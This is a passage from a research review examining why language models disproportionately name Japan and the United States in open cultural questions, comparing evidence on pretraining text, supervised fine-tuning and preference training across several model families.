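The difference may arise because developers know flattery is a fault and train against it. There is no agreed answer on whether a model should illustrate a question about festivals with Japan or Peru, and developers may not even count which countries it uses. Bosnjakovic's results offer some indirect support. Developers kept roughly the same order across the 14 scales that had a clearly bad end, but not across those that measured an outlook, such as optimism about AI, where no answer is correct. A model's tendency to pick a particular country seems more like an outlook than a fault, so there is less reason to expect it to change steadily in one direction.

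The split between major and minor releases may not hold for countries either. In Luther and Brown's survey, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 were nearly the same distance from American values (68.5 and 76.25 points), which fits that split, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were 105 points apart even though they share a version number.

### More varied claims about the same places

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models from four families, released between late 2022 and 2025. Newer models made a wider variety of claims about a topic than older ones in the Llama, Gemma and GPT families, but not in the Qwen family.

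For each of 155 topics, every model answered the same 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay. A language model split the answers into separate claims, about 70 million in all, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then measured the diversity of the claims with the Hill number at q = 1, which is the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse.

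They took care over a problem that also affects counts of countries. Two models can answer the same number of prompts and still not be equally well sampled, because a more varied model has more rare items left to discover. To correct for this, Wright and colleagues estimated coverage, the share of a model's output that consists of claims already seen in the sample:

V = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)

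In this formula, n is the number of claims collected, and f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of distinct claims that appeared exactly once and exactly twice. With 1,000 claims, of which 100 appeared once and 50 twice, coverage is about 90 per cent. The researchers trimmed every model's sample to the same coverage before comparing scores. The OLMo diversity scores lack this correction, so the true gap could be somewhat larger than the measured one of 158 versus 124 places.

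This is the longest and most careful series across several model families, and it is evidence against the common worry that models are becoming more alike in what they say. But even the most varied model made less varied claims than a set of ordinary web pages on the same topic.

More varied claims do not imply that newer models mention more countries. The topics were fixed in advance, and 125 of the 155 concerned a person or event connected with a particular country. A model that once produced three different claims about a Japanese festival and now produces ten has become more varied by this measure, even if it mentions Japan as often as before. The results for each family also differ from those for open questions. Llama's claims became more varied across its releases, but the number of places it mentions fell between Llama-3.1 and Llama 4. Qwen shows the opposite pattern. The two studies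 cover different parts of each family's release history, so these results do not contradict each other, but they are a reason to treat variety in claims and variety in places separately.

### Why better knowledge need not spread the mentions

Newer models also seem better at identifying how cultures relate to one another. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* (ICML 2026) tested eight models on 170 countries and nine subjects, including food, religion, holidays and currency. Instruct models matched human judgements of cultural patterns better than older models, though larger ones were not reliably better than smaller ones.

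The method looks at patterns instead of single facts. For each subject, the researchers asked a model the same question about every country and recorded the probability it gave each possible answer. They then linked countries with similar answers into a network and measured how many distinct patterns it contains and how much the countries have in common. Currency has many patterns and little overlap, since most countries have their own. Religion has a few patterns that divide the world into blocks.

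Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the subjects by how much they expected the answers to vary between countries, and the researchers compared the models with that ranking. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an account from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, reports that GPT-2, from 2019, treated all countries as alike. The newer models did not, but all eight went wrong on food, treating national dishes like currencies, as if each country's cooking were unrelated to its neighbours'.

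The contrast between old and new models therefore rests partly on a model that predates modern chatbots, and it shows little about changes between recent releases. The study also left out the large commercial models. Most importantly, every question named a country, so the study did not test which countries the models mention when none is given.

That choice is what separates knowledge from mentions. The probability that a model gives a certain answer to an open question can be written as

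P(answer) = Σ P(country | question) × P(answer | question, country)

where the sum runs over all countries. The first factor is how likely the model is to pick a country, and the second is what it says once it has picked. Better knowledge improves the second factor and can leave the first exactly as it was. Suppose a model picks Ethiopia in one of every thousand answers about breakfast, and a new release raises its accuracy on Ethiopian breakfasts from 40 to 90 per cent. Users who name Ethiopia will notice a great improvement. Everyone else will still see Ethiopia once in a thousand answers.

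The GPT series shows this separation within a single family, at least for values. Tao and colleagues repeated their survey with prompts telling the model to answer as a person born and living in a given country. Naming the country reduced the average distance by 0.28 for GPT-3, 0.85 for GPT-4o and 1.04 for GPT-4. The newer models were therefore much better at answering for a named country, but GPT-4o's default position was no closer to the world's than GPT-3's. For Jordan, naming the country cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland, GPT-4o's closest match by default, it raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43, perhaps because the model's answers exaggerated traits associated with Finns.

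Other researchers have found the same gap outside value surveys. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026), most of the models tested did more than 10 percentage points worse on culturally specific tasks when only the prompt's language indicated the culture than when the prompt stated it.

The same researchers found that pushing models towards locally correct answers made the answers less varied. A better-informed release could therefore score lower on diversity and look more skewed because it answers more Hindi questions with Indian examples. Claude's low Hindi score is ambiguous for the same reason.

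Models may not mention most often the countries they know best, so wider knowledge might not even out the skew. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared where GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and models from the Claude and Qwen families placed 40 countries on a map of values with where the latest survey data put them. Iran was the most accurately placed, with an average error of 0.091. Japan came 38th, with an error of 0.338, and all four models placed it less accurately than Iran. Yet the models in the 24-language study named Japan more often than any other foreign country, while Iran does not appear among the twelve countries whose mentions that study counts. The comparison is imperfect because the models in the 24-language study are older, and knowing a country's values is not the same as knowing its food and crafts.

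## How much does the mix of pretraining text explain?

Pretraining text explains much of why answers vary between languages, and it may explain why base models from different families name the United States at different rates. It explains Japan's prominence less well, because Japan accounts for only a small part of the English web text that researchers have measured.

### From text to mentions

If q is how often each country follows a certain phrase in the pretraining text, and p is the probability the model gives it, the average penalty for poor predictions is

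L = −Σ q ln p

Pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. So if 6 per cent of sentences beginning "A famous festival takes place in" continue with Japan and 1 per cent with Peru, a well-trained base model should give the two countries roughly those probabilities.

A model's temperature setting, T, can then widen the gap. It controls how random the output is by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5, Japan's six-to-one lead over Peru becomes 36 to one, so a modest lead in the text can become a large lead in the answers even if later training adds no preference for Japan. A model trained on more text about a country also learns more about it, so it has more to write when that country comes up.

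Older base models do seem to copy how often countries appear in their training text. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, had ten of them complete phrases like "I live in" and compared the probabilities of 127 countries with each country's number of English speakers. All ten models gave Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini less than a third of their share. For GPT-NeoX, an open model, the researchers also counted country names in its training text, and measured the shortfall as

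ER = Σ t ln(t / p)

The sum covers only countries whose share of the reference data, t, is more than three times the model's probability, p. The result was 0.46 with English speakers as the reference and 0.08 with the training text, so the model's probabilities were much closer to the shares in its training text than to those in the English-speaking population. Model size made little difference.

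Schwöbel and colleagues note that this is a correlation and that they did not establish its cause. "I live in" is also an easy case, because people who write it usually name their own country next. Someone writing about festivals is often choosing an example, and the most interesting example need not come from the country mentioned most often.

### Tracing answers to documents

The most detailed attempt to link cultural answers to particular documents is *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024). Li, Goel and colleagues had OLMo-7B, an early OLMo model with public training text, complete sentences about the dinner and clothing of a neighbour from each of 110 cultures, 300 times per culture and topic. They then searched the training text for documents that mentioned each food or garment close to the name of a culture. They counted an item as memorised for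 a culture if its link with that culture was far stronger than with the others.

The model had memorised more items for cultures that appeared in more documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Items from common cultures also turned up in completions about rarer ones. For example, the model described South Korean neighbours as wearing kimonos, which it had memorised as Japanese. This is one way a large amount of text about a country can spread its customs into answers about other places.

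However, memorised items made up only 4 per cent of the food responses and under 1 per cent of the clothing responses. Most responses were generic, such as chicken, rice or jeans. The prompts also named a culture, so the study shows how text affects what a model writes about a country, not how often it picks that country.

Earlier evidence was mixed. Li and colleagues' *CULTURE-GEN* compared the variety of items each model produced for a culture on a given topic with how often the culture and topic appeared together in RedPajama, an open imitation of Llama's training text. Across eight topics and three models, the correlations (Kendall's τ) ranged from −0.32 to 0.35. They were mostly positive for Mistral-7B but negative on all eight topics for Llama 2. If more text about a culture led to more varied answers, Llama 2 should have shown the clearest positive correlation.

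Tracing answers to training text also cannot easily separate the effects of pretraining from those of later tuning. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched the training data of OLMo-2-32B for passages related to its answers on moral questions. For English answers, 96.4 per cent of the documents found came from pretraining and 2.8 per cent from later tuning. But there is far more pretraining text than tuning text, so most matches would probably come from pretraining even if tuning had determined the model's answers.

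### Differences between languages

The strongest statistical link between text and mentions is across languages. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared each language's share of Common Crawl with the average diversity score of their eight models in that language. The Spearman rank correlation across the 24 languages is 0.84. For individual models, it is 0.63 for Command-R, 0.65 for Llama, and between 0.76 and 0.81 for the other six.

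Extra text matters less once a language has plenty of it. English has ten times French's share of Common Crawl but averages only eight more places (157 against 149). This is partly why the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the data fit a straight line, is only 0.50. There are also large exceptions. Hindi has about seven times as much text as Galician but half as many places (56 against 113). Galician may benefit from its similarity to Portuguese and Spanish, which both have far more text.

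Much of the correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and its diversity score comes from own-country references and non-answers, which are both common in languages with little text. Calculated from the published figures, the rank correlation between the combined share of these responses and the diversity score is −0.90. Holding that combined share constant reduces the Common Crawl correlation from 0.84 to about 0.44, which is only just distinguishable from chance with 24 languages. Text may still have an effect, because scarce text could itself cause models to name the home country or no place at all. But the result suggests that the low scores in Bengali and Amharic mostly reflect own-country references and non-answers.

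The correlation cannot explain differences between families that answer in the same language. A language's share of Common Crawl is the same for all eight models, yet their diversity scores in Chinese range from 98 for Qwen to 188 for Command-R. Alibaba presumably trained Qwen on more Chinese text than Cohere used for Command-R, so Qwen should have scored higher if more text in a language were enough to produce varied answers.

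Common Crawl is also only a proxy for the models' training text. The researchers used a snapshot from October 2025, after all eight models had been released. Developers filter the archive in different ways and add books, code and other material, so the language mix of each model's training text could be quite different from the archive's.

### Families differ before tuning

Base models are better for comparing families because they show the effect of pretraining before any tuning. In English, the Qwen2.5 base models mention the US roughly two to four times as often as the Llama-3.1 base models.

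The raw counts are hard to compare directly because some base models often failed to give a usable answer. The prompt included two worked examples that each named a country, and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues counted an answer as missing if it merely copied one of them. The larger Llama model gave no usable answer to 783 questions. The US appears in about 36 per cent of its usable answers, the same as for Qwen2.5-7B. But Llama's answers also named many other countries, averaging more than two mentions per answer from the twelve countries the study reports.

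The table therefore shows each country's share of the mentions of those twelve countries, calculated from the published counts.

| Base model | Questions without a usable answer | US share | Japan share | India share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 354 | 13% | 15% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 783 | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 30 | 34% | 13% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-27b | 28 | 25% | 13% | 16% |
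| Mistral-7B | 52 | 20% | 14% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 265 | 45% | 11% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 248 | 44% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 182 | 48% | 14% | 12% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 109 | 16% | 10% | 14% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 155 | 32% | 9% | 18% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 608 | 45% | 8% | 10% |

By this measure, Qwen's base models favour the US about three times as strongly as Llama's. The three Qwen sizes give similar results, as do the two Llama sizes, so this looks like a real difference between the two families before tuning.

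It is less certain that the mix of countries in the text causes the difference. The two OLMo-2 models were trained on largely the same text, but the US share is 16 per cent in the smaller and 32 per cent in the larger, so model size, or how well a model follows the worked examples, can apparently matter a lot too. Some developers also add question-and-answer material to pretraining, which could make a base model behave more like a finished assistant.

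OLMo is the best family for checking whether the mix of pretraining text explains the differences, because its developer publishes the training text. The US share is almost three times as high in OLMo-3-7B as in OLMo-2-7B. If the mix of text is the cause, the US should also take up more of the newer model's training text, or at least more of the passages about customs, food and similar subjects. Counting country names in both collections would be a fairly easy way to test this.

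Even before tuning, Japan comes up on 7 to 18 per cent of the questions in the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen base models, and more often than the US in both Llama models. Tuning adds to this preference, making Japan more common in each of these families.

The amount of text about Japan seems too small to explain this. Japan accounted for under 3.4 per cent of the English cultural web text that Sahu and colleagues tagged. In RedPajama, the nationalities that appear in the most documents are American, French, British, Chinese and Indian. The US also leads in the four image-caption collections that *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) examined, with 14 to 21 per cent of the captions that could be matched to a country, though Japan is among the other frequent countries.

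The total amount of text about a country may matter less than how often that text describes national customs. An article about an American election mentions the US many times but may not help a model answer an open question about tea or festivals. Text about Japan may more often present something as a national custom, which would be more useful for such a question. Nobody appears to have counted how often pretraining text presents customs this way for each country.

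### An American default and Japanese examples

Evidence from inside the models seems at first to conflict with Japan's prominence. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B 9,261 everyday situations based on the social norms of 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to advise the host what to do with it. In Indonesia, hosts usually open it later.

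The researchers asked each question with and without the country's name. Both times, they recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before it began to answer. They measured how far the name moved that state as

shift = ‖h_named − h_unnamed‖ / ‖h_unnamed‖

where h is the state and ‖ ‖ is its length. A small shift means that the model was already in nearly the same state without the name. Of the 75 countries, the US had the smallest shift in all three models, at 52 to 73 per cent of the average for countries outside the English-speaking group. In this sense, a model given no country behaves as if the situation took place in the US.

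When the country was named, countries with larger shifts also gained more answers that matched their documented norms. The correlations were 0.56 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen, and they remain between 0.40 and 0.59 without the five English-speaking countries. With no country named, the advice matched the norms of those five countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than the norms of the others. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

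In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar default with another method. They identified patterns of internal activity associated with 22 countries and compared them with the activity when models responded to creative writing prompts that named no country. Across Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, 33 per cent of responses were closest to the US pattern and 27 per cent to the UK pattern.

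These results are compatible with answers that favour Japan, because the tasks differ. Advice about a gift has to assume some set of manners but doesn't have to mention a place. In the 24-language study, models had to choose a place, and a model with American assumptions might still choose a foreign one to illustrate a custom, as an American writer might if asked for an interesting tea tradition.

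The results by topic in the 24-language study give this explanation some support. The US overtakes Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan falls to third or fourth place on politics and history. Japan leads on the other seven topics, which include food, the arts and daily life. But nobody has directly tested whether an American default and a preference for Japanese examples occur together. A researcher could do so by repeating the measurement of internal states with the instruction to choose a place and checking whether Japan then has the smallest shift.

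The models' internal states also suggest that different families have learned much the same picture of the world. Arif and colleagues measured how close each pair of countries was inside each model. These distances correlated at 0.86 between Llama and Qwen, and at 0.70 between Gemma and each of the other two. The researchers think this reflects shared training text. Some of the agreement could come from learning the same facts, since countries whose people give similar answers to the World Values Survey also tend to be close together in the models. All three models were also tuned to answer users' questions, which may have shaped their internal states. Even so, if families learn from much of the same text, pretraining is more likely to explain their similarities than their differences.

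### Do models leave out countries they know little about?

A model might rarely mention Nigeria because it knows little about the country. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge with 100 questions on population and health statistics. It asked the same questions about Nigeria, the UK and the US in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yorùbá, Igbo and Hausa.

In English, eight models averaged 20 per cent accuracy on questions about Nigeria, 49 per cent on the UK and 50 per cent on the US. Switching the Nigerian questions from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 9 points. Letting the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language made almost no difference, so they mostly lacked the facts rather than the ability to express them in that language.

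That gap depends on the kind of fact, which weakens its support for the idea that models leave out what they don't know. When Afolabi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries, it correctly answered 96 per cent of questions on culture and 98 per cent on politics, but only 26 per cent on statistics. Open questions about food and customs call for cultural knowledge rather than statistics such as fertility rates. A model that knows basic cultural facts about all these countries could mention far more of them than the models in the 24-language study do. However, the test had only about 13 culture questions per country, and they covered well-known facts, so the results do not show that the model could describe a typical wedding in Chad.

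The models scored almost the same on US and UK statistics, even though the US is much more prominent online. Yet the models in the 24-language study mention the US almost five times as often as the UK, averaged over the languages that are official in neither country. Models with similar knowledge of two countries can therefore mention one far more often than the other, although the two studies tested different models and statistics are only one kind of knowledge.

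In the study of OLMo-7B by Li, Goel and colleagues, the five cultures with the most memorised foods were Mexico, India, Japan, Morocco and Nigeria. Morocco and Nigeria are not among the twelve countries that models mention most in the 24-language study.

Models can also have knowledge that ordinary prompts do not bring out. Khanuja and colleagues strengthened the patterns associated with a chosen country while a model was writing. They compared the resulting text from Gemma-2-9B with its ordinary responses to prompts that named the country. Judge models rated the cultural references as rarer in the strengthened version in 53 per cent of comparisons, and in the ordinary version in 17 per cent. The researchers added no new facts, so the model must already have had some of this knowledge.

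Models' lack of knowledge probably limits how often they mention the least documented places. For example, OLMo-7B had memorised no clothing for 65 of the 110 cultures. But lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason Japan appears so much more often than France or Egypt.

### What outsiders cannot test

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the mix of text used to train GPT, Claude or Gemini, so outsiders cannot directly test whether it causes the differences between those families. Some open models also have few published details. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that about 8 per cent of Llama 3's training data was multilingual, but it found no exact breakdown for Mistral or GPT-4. Even a full breakdown by language would not show how much of the English text is about Japan, India or Nigeria.

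*How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audited six public text collections, including Wikipedia and the Dolma collection used for OLMo, to find out why models default to American English. A similar audit of which countries these collections cover would show what text many developers had available, but not what each one kept, removed or repeated during training.

A direct test requires models that differ only in their training text. *MAPLE* (2026) provides most of what this test needs. It trained some models on news from a single continent and others on a mixture from Africa, America, Asia and Europe, each with 41.9 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Giving those models the 1,320 open questions would show how closely mentions of countries follow the mix of text. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and many kinds of writing, so the effect might be larger or smaller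 for them.

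## How much does tuning after pretraining explain?

Tuning accounts for much of Japan's prominence. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested eight open models before and after tuning. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight, while mentions of the United States rose in only four. The researchers conclude that the skew first becomes clear with supervised fine-tuning.

### Eight models before and after

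Across the eight pairs of base and instruct models, average mentions of Japan on the English questions rose from 148 in the base models to 341 in the instruct models, and mentions of the US rose from 299 to 343.

However, the base models gave no usable answer to 243 questions on average, compared with 13 for the instruct models. Among the questions they answered, Japan's share rose from about 14 per cent in the base models to 26 per cent in the instruct models, while the US share fell from about 28 to 26 per cent. These figures are approximate, because one answer can name several countries. They suggest that tuning makes models name Japan more often on average, but not the US.

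The missing answers cannot explain the increase in mentions of Japan. The Gemma and Mistral base models each left at most 52 questions unanswered, and mentions of Japan still more than doubled in all three.

Llama-3.1-70B's base version named Japan in 44 per cent of its usable answers, against 32 per cent for the instruct version. These figures are harder to interpret because the base version also tended to name several countries at once. A base model that receives a list of questions and answers may continue the list, inventing questions about other countries. The table therefore again gives shares of all mentions of the twelve countries with published counts. The last two columns convert the entropy scores into an equivalent number of equally common places.

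| Model | Japan, base | Japan, instruct | US, base | US, instruct | Equally common places, base | Equally common places, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 36% | 13% | 35% | 39 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19% | 40% | 16% | 32% | 43 | 29 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 13% | 31% | 34% | 25% | 24 | 33 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 13% | 31% | 25% | 35% | 29 | 40 |
| Mistral-7B | 14% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 39 | 24 |
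| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 28% | 45% | 27% | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 45% | 44% | 23% | 25 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14% | 30% | 48% | 33% | 27 | 18 |

By this measure, Japan's share rises in every pair, including Llama-3.1-70B. The US share rises in the four pairs where it was below 30 per cent in the base model and falls in the four where it was above.

Tuning therefore makes the models more alike in the combined share of these mentions that goes to Japan and the US, which ranges from 29 to 64 per cent in the base models and from 55 to 73 per cent in the instruct models. But the models still divide that share differently between the two countries. Mistral-7B gives the US two and a half times Japan's share, while Qwen2.5-32B gives Japan twice the US share.

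Adding three OLMo models to the eight allows a rough estimate of how much of a finished model's preference was already in the base model. For the US, the correlation between a model's share before and after tuning is about −0.7. The models that named the US least before tuning tended to name it most afterwards, so pretraining alone can't explain which finished models favour the US. For Japan, the correlation is about 0.8 in the eight pairs, which suggests that tuning amplifies a preference the base models already have. It falls to 0.5 with the OLMo models included, mainly because OLMo-3-7B has the smallest Japanese share of any base model and one of the largest after tuning. Models from the same family are not independent, so these correlations are only a rough guide.

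### Are the instruct models less even?

In the table by Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, entropy fell in seven of the eight pairs and rose slightly in Gemma-2-9b, from 0.70 to 0.71, although they write that it fell in every model.

The number of exceptions rises to two if the researchers divided each score by the logarithm of that version's own number of places, as their wording suggests. The scores make this very likely. The OLMo-2-7B base model scores 0.84 and mentions 102 places. If the researchers had used 195 countries for every version, that score would mean its mentions were as varied as 84 equally common places. Its published counts show 97 mentions of the US and 617 of the twelve countries together, so each of the other 90 places would have to appear about 14 times, with almost no variation between them. Real counts fall much more steeply from common places to rare ones.

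When the calculation uses each version's own number of places, six of the eight models become more concentrated after tuning, and the other two, both Gemma models, become more varied. Google may have tuned Gemma in a way that avoids the usual narrowing, but the evidence is weak because the two models are only different sizes of the same generation.

Tuning also tends to increase the number of places the models mention. The average diversity score rises from 116 to 149, and only the two larger Qwen models mention fewer places after tuning. In most of these models, tuning adds rarely mentioned countries but also gives the most frequently mentioned ones a larger share.

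### The prompt changed as well

The two groups differ in prompt format as well as tuning. The instruct models received each question in the usual chat format, while the base models received it after a list of worked examples.

Those examples could have affected which countries the base models named. The two that named a country were about its dominant religion and its sacred texts, which may have made India a more likely answer. India appears in about 14 per cent of the base models' answers and 7 per cent of the instruct models' answers, and the change of prompt could explain some of that drop. Excluding the example countries from the counts could also have removed some genuine answers, if those countries ever included Japan or the US.

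The researchers also gave three OLMo instruct models the base-model prompt, which serves as a control. The answers changed somewhat, particularly in the two smaller models, but the same countries stood out. If the prompt had caused most of the skew, these models should have answered much more like base models.

The control is reassuring for OLMo but does not cover the Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Qwen pairs. It also tests only one direction, and nobody can run the reverse test fairly because a base model has not learned to treat a chat message as a request.

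A separate experiment, Bladon and Bent's test of opinions on disputes between countries, also showed a large effect of tuning. Unusable answers were less of a problem here, as six of the seven base models gave at least 99 per cent of their probability to the two permitted answers. Excluding GLM 4, the spread of a model's preferences across countries (the standard deviation) was between 2.4 and 8.9 percentage points before tuning and between 7.7 and 33.6 points afterwards. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 3.9 to 30.3 points.

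GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, instead fell from 19.9 points to 3.8. Bladon and Bent suspect that its published base model had already been trained on instruction data. They also accept that base models may have preferences that a forced-choice test does not reveal.

### OLMo at each stage of tuning

The OLMo models show more precisely when the answers change. The table gives the number of English questions without a usable answer, the mentions of Japan and the US, and the equivalent number of equally common places. OLMo-3-7B-Think starts from the same base model as OLMo-3-7B and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

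| Model | Stage | No usable answer | Japan | US | Equally common places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Base | 109 | 64 | 97 | 49 |
| | After SFT | 252 | 130 | 520 | 24 |
| | Instruct | 53 | 163 | 566 | 26 |
| OLMo-2-32B | Base | 155 | 61 | 216 | 31 |
| | After SFT | 33 | 361 | 390 | 26 |
| | Instruct | 44 | 221 | 368 | 37 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Base | 608 | 35 | 186 | 33 |
| | After SFT | 85 | 395 | 212 | 27 |
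| | Instruct | 41 | 478 | 171 | 22 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | After SFT | 88 | 453 | 213 | 24 |
| | Final | 200 | 386 | 289 | 27 |

In OLMo-3-7B, mentions of Japan rise from 35 to 395 after supervised fine-tuning and to 478 in the finished model. Japan's share of answered questions rises from 5 per cent to 32 and then 37, so supervised fine-tuning accounts for more than four-fifths of the increase. In OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning mostly adds mentions of the US, which rise from 97 to 520, and then to 566 in the finished model. The US share of answered questions rises from 8 to 49 per cent, then falls slightly to 45 because the finished model answers more questions.

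The largest change in each model therefore comes with supervised fine-tuning, as Fernandez de Landa and colleagues say. But the prompt also switches from the list of examples to the chat format at this step. The control makes it unlikely that the switch caused most of the change, though the switch probably contributed to it.

The effects of later training on preferences and rewards vary by model. This training increased mentions of Japan in OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-2-7B but cut them by more than a third in OLMo-2-32B. The countries OLMo-2-32B mentioned were also more varied than its base model's, another exception to the claim that tuning narrows the range. In the Think model, this last stage raised mentions of the US by about a third and of India from 105 to 179.

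The two finished OLMo-3 models are the clearest evidence that tuning can create differences between assistants. They share a base model, so pretraining cannot explain their differences. The US appears in 13 per cent of the instruct model's answers and 26 per cent of the Think model's, and India in 7 and 16 per cent. Japan is still the most common country for both, at 37 and 34 per cent. Part of the difference could come from reasoning before answering rather than from the tuning examples, since the Think model also failed to give a usable answer five times as often.

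Conversely, the OLMo-2 models show that similar tuning can have different effects on different base models. The developer tuned both sizes on versions of the Tülu 3 dataset. Supervised fine-tuning increased mentions of the US more than fivefold in the smaller model but less than twofold in the larger one. In the larger model, it also increased mentions of Japan almost sixfold.

Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, also found that the effect of tuning data depended on the model. They tuned Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models on 9 to 13 datasets in each of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. They then compared properties of each dataset, such as the variety of its vocabulary and how similar its examples were in meaning, with the tuned models' scores on cultural tests. Some correlations were strong. For instance, Llama tended to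 do better in Arabic on one test when its tuning data scored high on a mainly semantic measure (a correlation of 0.85). High scores on the corresponding measure in Japanese were associated with worse results for Mistral on another test (−0.68). No property predicted good results across models and languages. Individual correlations are uncertain with so few datasets per language, but the results give no reason to expect the same tuning data to affect every family in the same way.

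### An earlier study of opinions and dialects

Researchers had linked tuning to a tilt toward the United States before anyone noticed the tilt toward Japan. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine models built on Llama 2 and Mistral, including base models, versions after supervised fine-tuning and finished assistants. It measured how closely each model's probabilities matched the answers that people in each of seven countries had given to 245 survey questions.

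Tuning moved every assistant closer to American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but made little difference relative to opinion in Germany, Australia and Brazil. These models are now old, and the results measure agreement with Americans, not how often the models mention America. But the results show that tuning can favour a country even when nobody designed it to.

Ryan and colleagues also used a word-guessing game to test how well the models understood American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Before tuning, accuracy was low and about equal for all three groups. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral on one dataset raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Preference training afterwards changed accuracy much less, so in this test too, most of the gap between countries appeared with supervised fine-tuning.

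### The countries in the tuning data

The available counts do not show that Japan is common in OLMo-3's supervised fine-tuning examples, as one would expect if this stage taught the model to name Japan. Sahu and colleagues tagged 1.5 million prompts from Dolci Instruct, the data for this stage, and found that India was the most common place in the cultural prompts. China and the US were both in the top ten.

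After training on this data, OLMo-3-7B named Japan 395 times, India 97 times, and China and Russia 26 times each. The number of prompts about a country is therefore a poor guide to how often the model names it.

This comparison has an important gap because Sahu and colleagues tagged only the prompts in the tuning data, not the answers. They assumed that a good answer to a cultural prompt would also be cultural. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but tagging only the prompts misses the cases that matter most here. If a prompt asks for an unusual festival to use in a story, and the example answer describes one in Kyoto, the tags will not record Japan. The answers also matter because supervised fine-tuning normally trains a model to produce them.

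Translation may also inflate some of the counts. Sahu and colleagues treat most translation requests as cultural. One of their examples from Dolci is a request to translate a scene about a knight and a king into Brazilian Portuguese, which their tagging model marked as being about Brazil. Thousands of such prompts would raise a country's rank without containing anything about its food or weddings. India's lead might partly reflect translation into its many languages, but Sahu and colleagues do not break the ranking down by task.

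Cultural material is also a much smaller part of tuning data than of pretraining text. It makes up 65 per cent of the tagged web pages but 12 per cent of the Dolci prompts, where mathematics accounts for 42 per cent. The share then rises to 18 per cent in UltraFeedback, the preference-training dataset, and falls to under 1 per cent in the reasoning data, although Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline through the later stages.

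If only a small share of the tuning data concerns culture, a few examples might have more influence on which countries a model mentions. This could happen without anyone intending it, since a developer who concentrates on mathematics and code may never check which countries appear in the other answers.

Adding more cultural examples does not seem to have a strong effect. Sahu and colleagues gave a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya, extra training on 475,000 examples they had tagged as cultural. Its score rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms but fell by 0.8 on a test of everyday cultural knowledge and by 5 in mathematics. Attaching the cultural tags to the full dataset raised the social norms score by 8 points, but the cultural knowledge score still fell by 1. Sahu and colleagues did not track which countries the model named in either experiment.

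A better check would count the countries named in the answers in OLMo's tuning data. This is practical because the developer releases the full training data as well as the models (Willison, 2025, *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*). Comparing OLMo-3's data with OLMo-2's would be especially useful. Dolci reuses material from Tülu 3, so the examples that changed between the two collections are a natural place to look for the cause of the switch from the US to Japan.

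### Can a behaviour appear without examples of it?

Even with a complete count, we might not find the cause. In work posted on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee tried to remove particular behaviors from OLMo-3-7B by deleting the tuning examples they thought were responsible, but mostly failed.

Rosser and Lee used a scaled-down version of the real tuning process, which adjusted a small set of added parameters and used about 25,000 examples. They chose seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and giving answers friendly to the Chinese Communist Party. They then used several methods to rank the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour. One method had another language model read every example, and others used the model's internal activity. Finally, they removed the top 10 or 25 per cent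 of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with one retrained after the same number had been removed at random.

For most behaviours, removing targeted examples worked no better than removing random ones. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10 per cent did not make the model produce this combination less often. Targeted removal reliably reduced only the refusal of harmful requests.

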